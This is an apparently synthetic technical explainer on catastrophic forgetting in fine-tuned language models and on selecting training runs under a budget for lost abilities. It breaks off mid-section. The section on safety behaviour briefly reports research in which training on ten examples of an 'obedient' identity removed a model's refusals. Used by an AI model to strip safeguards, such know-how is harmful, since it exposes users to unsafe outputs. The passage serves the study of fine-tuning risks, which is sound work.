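# Adding a skill to a language model under a fixed budget for lost abilities

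## What it means to add a skill at a capped cost

Catastrophic forgetting happens when new training makes a neural network lose abilities it already had. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, the loss is usually partial. A model trained on bar-exam questions may become much better at law but several points worse at writing code or refusing dangerous requests. One way to manage this is to set a forgetting budget, the most loss the developer will accept, before training begins. The developer then looks for the training that improves the new skill most without exceeding that budget.

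Developers often face this problem because building a new model for every new demand costs too much. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, say that developers commonly train an existing model further for this reason. The skills they add include Spanish and Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, work with chemistry, the use of software tools and the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. A company that connects a general model to its booking system also wants to add a skill without losing much of the model's other abilities.

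### How a language model gets its abilities

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The model turns text into probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the model's weights, and large models have billions of them.

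Pretraining sets the model's weights, which start out random. It runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token is "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the next token can teach a model a great deal, since completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history.

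Training lowers the loss in small gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and a step moves each weight the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far a step goes. As Joshi and colleagues remark, the model learns nothing and forgets nothing at η = 0. A large η can teach the new skill but may move the weights far enough to damage the model's other abilities.

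Batch size is the number of examples that a step averages over. Wollowski (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Large Language Models* that the weights may fluctuate when each step uses a single example. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A set of 100,000 examples takes 3,125 steps per epoch in batches of 32 and 6,250 in batches of 16, so when the learning rate is low, a smaller batch gives the weights more steps per epoch in which to change.

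### Training a finished model further

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained weights. Its plainest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or a stronger model, supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. For a prompt x with the example answer y, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the answer after the prompt and the earlier tokens. It is the pretraining loss again, on different text.

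Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own, a checker scores each one, and training raises the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If a model gets a chemistry question right in three of eight attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375. In the simplest version of the method, each right answer is then weighted by +0.625 in the update and each wrong one by −0.375. This is called on-policy training because the model learns from answers it produces during training, whereas SFT on somebody else's answers is off-policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found less forgetting with on-policy training, though Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the settings used for SFT.

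Either kind of training can change all the weights or learn only a small correction to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a correction. A network stores its weights in large tables (matrices). For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. This leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

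How far has fine-tuning moved a model? Comparing the weights before and after is a poor guide, since very different weights can yield the same outputs. KL divergence compares the outputs instead. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q over the same tokens,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the old model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the new model gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.236, −0.081 and −0.069, and the divergence is 0.085. If it gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the terms are 1.362, 0 and −0.195, and the divergence is 1.17. Identical probabilities give zero. Order matters, and swapping p and q in the first case gives 0.092. Marek and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both put the old model first, but Marek and colleagues compute the divergence on old material and Shenfeld and colleagues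 on the new task, so their figures measure different things. KL divergence is also not the same as lost ability. In the first case "yes" is still the most likely token, so a test that checks only the top answer would show no change.

### Why one skill disturbs another

In a standard network, every input passes through the same weights, so no skill has weights of its own. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, identifies this sharing as the underlying cause of catastrophic forgetting. Sharing also lets the network generalise, so one can't simply remove it. The fine-tuning gradient comes only from examples of the new task. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (Grossberg, 2020) states more generally that catastrophic forgetting can occur in any learning algorithm that updates shared weights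 from the error on the current batch and ignores past batches.

A little algebra makes this concrete. Write L_old for the loss on the old skills and L_new for the loss on the new one. After one small step on the new task, the old loss changes by roughly

−η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The product in brackets is positive when descending either gradient would raise and lower broadly the same weights, and the old skills then improve along with the new one. If the product is negative, the old skills get worse. The update doesn't depend on ∇L_old, so it does nothing to make the product positive.

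For skills that the model has already learned well, ∇L_old is close to zero, so this term nearly vanishes and the change in the old loss depends mainly on its curvature. If d is the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning, the old loss rises by about ½ dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_old. Moving the weights in a direction where the old loss is flat barely raises it, but moving them the same distance in a sharply curved direction can raise it a lot. The approximation holds only for small movements, and it may fail even for some of those. According to French's review, the landscape of weights seems to contain cliffs, where even a short move wrecks earlier learning.

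If every batch mixes old and new examples, the gradient reflects both. This is hard to do for a language model because its pretraining data are, in Marek and colleagues' words, "often massive, proprietary, or unavailable".

### From addition tables to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought the phenomenon to wide attention in 1989, in work on connectionist networks, the small neural networks that psychologists used as models of memory. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got them all right, and then on the 17 "twos" sums. According to French, accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. Five rounds later it was 1%, and after fifteen rounds the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. A year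 later, Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in networks of other sizes and types.

It was less clear how much of the old learning was really gone. The early tests counted a sum as forgotten if any of the network's outputs was too far from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long relearning took, and often found that a network that had apparently lost everything could recover it very quickly. Later work found cases where more had been lost.

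Grossberg called the underlying tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. A system has to be plastic enough to learn new material and stable enough to keep what it has. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, treat catastrophic forgetting as one end of a continuum. At the other end is entrenchment, where early learning is so fixed that the system barely learns later material. Many remedies of the 1990s tried to reduce the overlap between the network's internal patterns for old and new material, and some of them made generalisation worse. In the same decade, McRae and Hetherington found that in domains with a lot of internal regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference. Language is such a domain and pretraining supplies a very large sample, which may partly explain why language models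 tend to lose points while the 1989 network lost everything.

The best-known remedy of the deep-learning era is elastic weight consolidation, which a DeepMind team released as a preprint in December 2016 and published in a journal in 2017. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss of the new task B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

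Here aᵢ is the value that weight i had after the old task A, and Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. Fᵢ approximates the curvature H introduced above, one weight at a time. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. The factor λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

On a series of scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, springs of equal stiffness protected the old versions but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. Springs weighted by F let the network keep the old versions and learn new ones. On sets of ten Atari games, ordinary training never produced an agent that could play more than one game, while elastic weight consolidation produced agents that played several. Each game-playing network had to hold at most ten skills, whereas a language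 model has an open-ended range of them.

Evidence for large language models followed in 2023, in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. Luo, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models of one to seven billion weights on five writing tasks in a row, from simplifying text to composing headlines, and compared their general abilities with those of the starting models. All of the models lost some general ability. LLaMA-7b, an open model from Meta, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. MMLU questions have four options, so the final score is about what guessing would earn. Its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 58.7% to 40.4%. Alpaca, the same model after training on 52,000 general instructions, lost less, falling from 39.3% to 29.9% on MMLU and from 60.1% to 53.7% on reasoning.

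Training models to use tools caused similar problems. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) cites 2023 work by Zeng and colleagues in which models' general performance dropped after they were trained to act as agents. Luo and colleagues used one task order and one learning rate throughout, so their results show that severe forgetting happens under an ordinary training recipe, but not how much of it was necessary to learn the new skills.

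### Gain, drop and budget

Answering that requires two numbers for each run, meaning one training of the model with one method and choice of settings. The new-task gain is the score on the new skill after training minus the score before. The retention drop is the score on the old abilities before training minus the score after, averaged over a fixed set of tests called the retention suite. Both are measured in percentage points (pp). Luo and colleagues instead express forgetting as a percentage of the starting score, which is easy to confuse with percentage points. LLaMA's drop on MMLU, for example, is 13.2 pp, or 35% of its starting score.

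In a hypothetical example, a general model scores 40% on a tool-use test and 70% on its retention suite, and a developer fine-tunes it twice with different learning rates.

| | Tool use | Retention suite | New-task gain | Retention drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 70% | – | – |
| Run A | 66% | 61% | 26 pp | 9 pp |
| Run B | 64% | 69% | 24 pp | 1 pp |

A developer who looks only at tool use picks run A, which gains two more points of the new skill than run B but loses eight more points of general ability. Joshi and colleagues found real pairs of runs with a similar tradeoff. Looking only at retention is no better, because a developer could retain everything by not training at all. With a budget, the developer considers both measures and looks for the largest gain among runs that lose no more than a set amount. Of these two runs, B is the better choice under a budget of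 2 pp, with a gain of 24 pp, and A is the better choice under a budget of 10 pp.

Neither run beats the other on both gain and drop, so both lie on the trade-off frontier. A third run with a gain of 20 pp and a drop of 3 pp would not, because run B gains more and loses less. If the budget were 0.5 pp, all three runs would exceed it, and the untouched model, with a gain of zero, would be the only candidate until the developer found a training method that caused a smaller drop.

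## Choosing the abilities to protect and scoring them

The figures in that example depend on the retention suite. A run that drops 1 pp on one set of tests can drop 10 pp on another, so a developer has to choose which abilities to protect and how to score them before comparing runs. A November 2026 paper by Joshi and colleagues describes their suite in enough detail for others to copy it.

### A suite of nine abilities

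Joshi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion weights that can already hold a conversation and follow instructions. They added three skills in separate runs:

- **Chemistry.** The training set has 2,674 questions with four options each. The untouched model got 33.9% of the test questions right, not far above the 25% that guessing would earn.
- **Tool use.** The model has to pick the right software tool and fill in its arguments, and an answer counts only if both match the reference exactly. There are 4,046 training examples, and the starting score was 41.2%.
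- **The bar exam.** The training set has 1,501 multiple-choice legal questions with worked explanations. The starting score was 49.7%.

They deliberately chose skills with low starting scores. A model already near the top of a test has little to learn, so its weights may barely move, and almost any training method will seem to preserve its old abilities. The three scores also differ in what they measure. Joshi and colleagues removed 44 exact copies of training questions from the bar-exam test, but many of the remaining questions are rewordings of training questions, so the score reflects both recall and legal reasoning.

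The nine protected abilities combine six categories from a paper by Shenfeld and colleagues with three from work by Howard Chen and colleagues. The table lists each one's score before and after one supervised training run on the bar exam, which raised the score on the new skill by 23.3 percentage points.

| Ability | Test | Form of answer | Validation items | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
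| Writing code | MBPP and HumanEval | free | 250 | 414 | 60.1% | 45.4% |
| Following instructions | IFEval | free | 270 | 271 | 73.3% | 50.4% |
| Mathematics | MATH | free | 500 | 4,500 | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | free | 300 | 1,910 | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| Refusing harmful prompts | WildGuardTest | free | 300 | 1,425 | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| General knowledge | MMLU | options | 503 | 13,539 | 71.8% | 71.6% |
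| Common sense | HellaSwag | options | 500 | 9,542 | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Working out what a word refers to | WinoGrande | options | 300 | 967 | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | options | 350 | 467 | 47.9% | 39.3% |

The retention score is the average of the nine category scores. In this run it fell from 61.9% to 51.9%, a retention drop of 9.9 pp. Each category counts equally, however many questions it has, so a fall of 9 pp in a single category lowers the average by only 1 pp.

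The free-form answers need more careful grading. Joshi and colleagues ran the model's code to check whether it worked, because the standard grader for MBPP can fail a correct program over harmless differences in formatting. For MATH, they compared the final boxed answer with the reference. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format, and they scored each of its 834 instructions separately. For the two safety tests, another model, WildGuard, judged the responses. If a grader penalises a new style of answer, the model would appear to have lost an ability it still has, so the same grader has to score the model before and after training, and someone has to read a sample of the failures.

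Each test has a validation part, used to choose among runs, and a test part, used to report the chosen run's score. With dozens of runs to choose from, the winner will usually owe some of its validation score to luck, so the test part, which played no role in the choice, gives a fairer estimate. The tool-use test is not split this way. It has only 97 items, each worth about 1 pp, and questions held back from the training set proved a poor guide to performance on it. Joshi and colleagues therefore used all 97 both to choose runs and to report their scores. The set leaves out 32 questions, many of them hard, from the original benchmark's 100 and adds 29 others that are easier to improve on with fine-tuning.

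The same test can't measure both the new skill and an old one. When Joshi and colleagues repeated an experiment in which MMLU was the new skill, they left MMLU out of the retention average, because its gain from training would have hidden part of the loss on the other tests.

### Free-form answers fall furthest

In the table, scores fell by an average of 2.4 pp on the four tests with fixed options and 16.0 pp on the five free-form tests. Joshi and colleagues also found larger drops on free-form tests for all three new skills. At the highest learning rate they tried, free-form scores fell by 20 to 49 pp and multiple-choice scores by 3 to 8 pp.

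The choice of tests can therefore determine whether a run meets its budget. Under a budget of 3 pp, the bar-exam run in the table would pass on the four multiple-choice tests alone, fail by a wide margin on the five free-form ones, and fail on the full suite. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in their largest model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by averaging accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. They found that a KL penalty almost entirely eliminated forgetting in that model, but scores on this kind of test tend to fall least, so the result gives little evidence about the model's ability to write code or follow instructions.

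The reason for such a large gap is less certain. A model that chooses among given options can't get the format wrong, run on past the answer or switch language halfway. A long answer also offers more chances to fail. If training added a one-in-a-thousand risk at each token of an error that ruins the answer, a 300-token answer would fail about 26% of the time, while a one-letter answer would hardly be affected. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability with both free-form and multiple-choice questions, which would help to separate lost knowledge from a lost ability to express it. Their suite can't do this because its free-form and multiple-choice tests cover different subjects.

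Multiple-choice scores can also fall after fine-tuning. The TruthfulQA score fell by 8.6 pp in the bar-exam run, and the MMLU score fell further in the LLaMA model that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned. A test suite needs both multiple-choice and free-form tests, with enough free-form tests to represent how people will use the model.

### Abilities that standard tests leave out

Some losses appear only when the model gets a request outside its new specialty. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. They then gave the models prompts from IFEval that had nothing to do with food and counted how often the models recognised this. Qwen3-8B did so 99.6% of the time before training and 10.7% after. Given a greeting such as "Hello, world!", a fine-tuned model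 might reply with a figure for carbohydrates. The 10.7% measures whether the model can tell when its new skill doesn't apply, so it isn't an ordinary IFEval score.

The same study found failures on requests that needed an old ability and a new one together. When the meal description was in another language, the original models replied in that language 77.3% of the time, while the fine-tuned models did so 1.9% of the time. Tang and colleagues also tested eight models that others had fine-tuned for mathematics and shared online. On problems with extra instructions about format, the share of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the score for following the harder instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One model solved a problem about polynomials correctly but wrote the remainder as a capital R, although the prompt required lowercase throughout. Testing mathematics alone would have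 shown only the improvement. For a developer adding a booking tool to an assistant, the equivalent tests would include requests that need no booking, and booking requests in every language the assistant supports.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much wider suite, with 28 established benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. It divides abilities into what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. The second group includes how long the model's answers are and how readily it answers at all. The third covers tool use, citations, long documents and consistency over several turns of conversation. None of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting that the paper compares had measured tool use, citations or consistency over several turns.

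Thede and colleagues give the example of an 80-billion-weight Qwen model that they trained further on legal material. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, but its measure of robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Testing only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have shown no forgetting. Verbosity fell by 4.3%, which may not be a loss, since a lawyer might welcome shorter answers. Thede and colleagues accept that not every change is harmful. A budget therefore requires deciding before training which changes count as losses, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify an awkward one as a matter of style.

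They report changes relative to the starting score, and label a fall of 5 to 10% moderate, 10 to 20% major and more than 20% catastrophic. Relative changes and percentage points can rank the same losses differently. In the bar-exam run, instruction following lost the most points, 22.9 of its original 73.3, but resistance to jailbreaks lost a larger share, 10.9 points or half of its original score. Percentage points are easier to average across tests, while relative changes show the loss of a weak ability more clearly.

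### Safety behaviour

Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests because fine-tuning can easily disturb safety behaviour. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced an extreme case that Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had reported. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that taught it to identify as a completely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that it did not answer harmfully, fell from 100% to 0%.

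Training on ordinary data also weakens safety behaviour. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base Llama-2-7B model on two tasks in a row, one about safety or social bias and one on general question answering. They used three tasks of each kind and tried all nine pairs in both orders. Performance on the first task tended to fall, but the safety tasks lost an average of 17.9 pp when they came first, against 3.8 pp for the general tasks. The safety task lost more in all nine pairs. The largest loss was 46.9 pp on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, after training on common-sense questions.

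One possible explanation is the curvature of the old loss. Ung and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the largest curvature in any direction, after the first task. It was much higher for two of the three safety tasks than for the general tasks, so moving the weights by the same distance could harm performance on those two more. The third, a set of conversations about unsafe remarks, had lower curvature and lost only 0.8 to 4.4 pp. It was also the only free-form safety task, so its small loss goes against the pattern in Joshi and colleagues' results. However, its score came from a classifier that checked for toxic language and would miss many other faults.

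The damage also differed between groups of people. When Ung and colleagues trained a model to recognise toxic statements and then trained it on other questions, its accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims. The largest gap between the worst-affected group's loss and the overall loss was 10.1 percentage points. A developer who protects this kind of ability therefore needs a score for each group.

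A suite that tests whether the model refuses harmful requests should also include harmless requests that it ought to answer. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Thede and colleagues test both, along with questions that lack the information needed for an answer.

### Loss, KL divergence and the compute multiplier

Benchmark accuracy is easy to understand, but it covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. It can also hide gains on some questions and losses on others, as Harmon and colleagues show in work cited by *HyperRepair* (2026), a paper on restoring lost abilities. If a model newly fails 50 questions and newly solves 52, its accuracy hardly changes, but users who relied on it for the 50 it now fails will notice. Comparing answers question by question reveals these changes without further testing.

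Loss on text like the pretraining data covers much more. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define forgetting as the average rise in loss over a set E of old kinds of text, such as English prose and computer code:

forgetting = (1/|E|) · Σ (L_after − L_before)

The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When it rises by 0.1 nats, the probability the model gives to the right next token falls by about 10%, taking the geometric mean over positions. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Korean text, the loss rose by 0.66 nats, which cuts that probability nearly in half.

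The loss needs no questions or graders, but it needs suitable text. Pythia's pretraining data are public, but for most models the developer has to use a substitute. Pretraining text also contains few examples of an assistant refusing a dangerous request, so the loss barely measures abilities that the model acquired after pretraining. The loss can also rise when the model has forgotten nothing. Marek and colleagues point out that a model trained on two collections of text has no information at the first token about which collection the text comes from. After fine-tuning on Spanish, the model may give Spanish a higher probability at the start of every document, so its loss on English openings rises even if its English is intact. They avoided this by starting each sequence with a marker for its collection.

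KL divergence doesn't need correct answers either. Marek and colleagues regard forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data, and KL divergence measures that change directly. On text that the old model itself generated, it even equals the expected rise in loss. With p for the old probabilities and q for the new, at a single position:

Σᵢ pᵢ · (−ln qᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ · (−ln pᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) = KL(p ‖ q)

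KL divergence can rise while the loss on real text falls. In the earlier example, training moved the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a divergence of 0.085. If the three words occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in real text, the model has become more accurate and its loss has fallen by 0.092, but the divergence is still 0.085. KL divergence also does little to distinguish a harmless change of wording from a harmful change of fact. A budget in KL divergence therefore limits how much the model's predictions change, which is a cautious substitute for limiting the abilities it loses.

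Neither nats nor KL divergence gives an obvious sense of scale. Is a rise of 0.02 nats serious? Marek and colleagues convert the loss into a compute multiplier, which compares the fine-tuned model with an earlier stage of pretraining. If n(L) is the number of tokens on which a model of that size must train to reach a pretraining loss of L, then

compute multiplier = n(L_after) / n(L_before)

Suppose a model's loss was 3.02 after 27 billion tokens of pretraining and 3.00 after 30 billion. If fine-tuning raises the loss back to 3.02, the multiplier is 27/30, or 90%. Measured by loss on the old text, fine-tuning has undone a tenth of the pretraining. The same rise of 0.02 would undo a smaller share in a model that had trained only briefly, because loss falls faster early in pretraining.

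The multiplier expresses the damage as money and computer time, which a developer can weigh against the value of the new skill. But calculating it requires the curve of loss against pretraining tokens, which few people who fine-tune somebody else's model have. Marek and colleagues could draw the curve because they had pretrained the small models themselves. The multiplier also misses any damage that the loss doesn't measure. A multiplier of 90% doesn't mean that the model behaves as it did nine-tenths of the way through pretraining, because fine-tuning might have wiped out one ability and left the others intact, while the earlier model would have been slightly worse at everything.

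Benchmark accuracy is the most useful of the four measures for a budget that people outside the training team must understand. Loss or KL divergence on a broad range of text is a sensible second check, because either can reveal damage in areas that no benchmark covers.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

A fall in any of these measures can have two causes. Training may have overwritten what the model knew, or the knowledge may still be in the weights while the usual prompts fail to bring it out. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that the second happens often. Their hypothesis, as described in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), was that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to treat a prompt as one of the tasks it has just trained on. The old behaviour returned when the prompt looked less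 like the fine-tuning data.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a model whose knowledge they controlled. They invented 200,000 people with birthdays, universities and employers, pretrained the model on the biographies of 100,000 of them, and taught it to answer questions about those people. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

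To see whether the facts were gone, they trained the damaged model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The second half required facts that did not appear in the first, so the model could answer only if it still had them. It scored nearly 100% after those 150 steps and 96% at the end of the new training. Most of the apparent loss was therefore a loss of access to facts the model still had. The safety collapse described earlier was just as easy to reverse. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model brought the safety score from 0% back to about 99%.

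A model sometimes regains access to an ability without deliberate repair. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks, and tracked their scores on eight other tests of general ability. The scores dropped sharply after the counting stage and partly recovered when the models trained on the next skill. During training on counting, the probability that the model would produce a number while describing an ordinary picture rose along with the loss of general ability (rank correlation 0.84). One model captioned an image "There are 2 photos in the photo". It could still recognise what was in the picture, but it answered in the format of its recent training.

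Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, reproduced a similar fall and recovery with invented biographies and worked out a mechanism. Questions about different people resemble each other, so a training step on one new person also shifts the model's internal state for everyone else. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the shifts are similar and push every answer towards that part. Recall of old facts whose answers lie elsewhere falls, although the model retains the differences between those facts. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the common shift interferes with the new answers too, so training reverses it. Recall of the old facts then partly returns, even though they never reappear in the data.

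But recall later declined again, this time permanently, as smaller changes specific to each fact kept accumulating. When the new answers were spread across the whole vocabulary, recall declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery. Both kinds of forgetting can happen at once in the same model, and you can't tell them apart from a single score.

Other evidence for surviving knowledge is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version of the training, they found 54 cases in which the final model got every question about an earlier fact wrong. Learning a fact had raised the log-probability of the sentence stating it, and in the median case 69% of that rise remained. Many of the wrong answers contained material from facts learned later. O'Neill and colleagues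 call this evidence indirect because they didn't show that anyone could recover the facts.

Han and colleagues' study, from October 2026, shows why a loss of access can be hard to repair. A language model has a row of numbers, the output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying that row with its current internal state. When the new training text is Korean, many English tokens never appear as the right answer, so each training step lowers their scores slightly and nothing raises them again. Adam, the standard optimiser, scales updates to compensate for small gradients, so a tiny gradient that always points the same way produces a full-sized step.

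Han and colleagues measured the effect by freezing parts of the model during training on Korean. Freezing the output-embedding entries with the smallest gradients, which mostly belong to rarely seen tokens, removed 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five models and didn't harm the learning of Korean. Editing those rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, apparently because the rest of the network had adjusted to the changed rows and moving them back disturbed those adjustments. The finding also depends on the new data. Training on English instructions brought in little new vocabulary, and in untied models, which keep separate tables for input and output tokens, freezing the output embeddings then removed less than 3% of the forgetting.

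This gives a developer a way to choose what to test that takes little computation. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old kinds of text whose next token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, the share was 34% when the new data were mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.66 nats. The share ranked the risks correctly within each of three models, but it couldn't predict the size of the loss from one model to another. Abilities that rely on words rare or missing in the new data are therefore worth including in the suite.

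### What recoverable loss means for a budget

A loss of access, where the model retains an ability but users' prompts no longer bring it out, counts in full against the budget. Users see only the model's answers, so a refusal that none of their prompts can trigger protects nobody, even if the underlying knowledge remains. Developers should measure the retention drop with the prompts and settings that the finished product will use. If a longer prompt restores an ability and the developer intends to ship the model with that prompt, the score should be taken with it. The original model should be tested with the same prompt, because its score may rise too.

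When a run exceeds its budget, a developer can check whether a lost ability is recoverable with the test of Zheng and colleagues, which trains the model briefly on some examples of the ability and scores it on others. If most of the score comes back, a small repair may save the run, which would take less compute than starting again with gentler settings. The repair is further training, so the repaired model counts as a new run and needs a complete new set of scores, including the score on the new skill. The repair examples must come from outside the retention suite, or the suite will measure how well the model has memorised them.

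A drop in an ability may not reverse on its own. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, recovery depended on how the new answers were distributed, and recall of the recovered facts later declined. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, recovery came from training on another skill, which a developer may have no plans to add. The budget has to hold for the model that goes into use, so the score that counts is the one taken at the end of that model's training.

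## Setting the budget

Once a developer has a retention suite, the budget becomes a rule for choosing among runs. Let new(r) be the score of run r on the new skill and old(r) its average score on the retention suite, with new(0) and old(0) for the model before training. Then

gain(r) = new(r) − new(0)

drop(r) = old(0) − old(r)

and the budget rule is to

maximise gain(r) over all runs r with drop(r) ≤ ε

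Joshi and colleagues apply this rule to validation scores averaged over three seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples.

The drop can be negative, meaning the model improves on other tests. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, one run gained 12.1 pp on MMLU and scored 0.55 pp higher than the original model on five other tests. That run would meet a budget of zero, but a developer can't count on getting a similar result. Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) point out in *PMF-CL* that different tasks rarely share the same best weights, so some forgetting is usually unavoidable.

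The budget rule is a case of the ε-constraint method in multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of choosing between conflicting goals. The method optimises one goal and puts an upper bound on each of the others. Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, credit it to Haimes and colleagues, who published *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971). Two of the properties Miettinen and Hakanen list are useful here. Every run on the trade-off frontier is the right choice for some budget, because setting ε to that run's drop selects it. If only one run has the largest gain within the budget, that run is on the frontier. If two runs tie on gain, the developer should take the one with the smaller drop.

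### Two rival rules

Many developers take the run with the best score on the new skill. Joshi and colleagues mainly used a rule that maximises gain minus drop. Each of the three rules leads to a different choice among the same four invented runs.

| Run | Gain (pp) | Drop (pp) | Gain minus drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 31 | 12 | 19 |

Run D has the best new-task score, C has the largest gain minus drop, and B has the largest gain within a 3 pp budget for drop. Choosing D over C adds one point of the new skill and loses seven more points of old ability. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs with SFT, choosing by new-task score alone instead of by gain minus drop led to 2.2 pp more gain and 7.1 pp more drop.

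Choosing the run with the best new-task score, the largest gain minus drop, or the best score within a loss budget sometimes leads to the same run. For SFT on tool use, the run with the best new-task score also had the largest gain minus drop, and it met a budget of 3 pp because it gained 28.5 pp and lost 2.8 pp. On the bar exam, the first two rules again led to the same run, but it gained 23.3 pp and lost 9.9 pp. The best SFT run within a 3 pp budget gained only 7.3 pp. Maximizing gain minus drop puts no limit on the loss, as long as each lost point brings more than one point of gain.

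A point of gain and a point of drop also differ greatly in size, because the gain is measured on one test and the drop is averaged over nine abilities. If nothing else changed, a developer who maximises gain minus drop would give up 9 pp of mathematics, which adds only 1 pp to the average drop, for 1.1 pp more on the new skill.

### Why weighting the drop can miss a good run

One fix is to give the drop a weight w and maximise gain − w · drop. The weight is the number of points of gain the developer wants for each point of drop. A careful developer might set it at 3 or 5 instead of 1.

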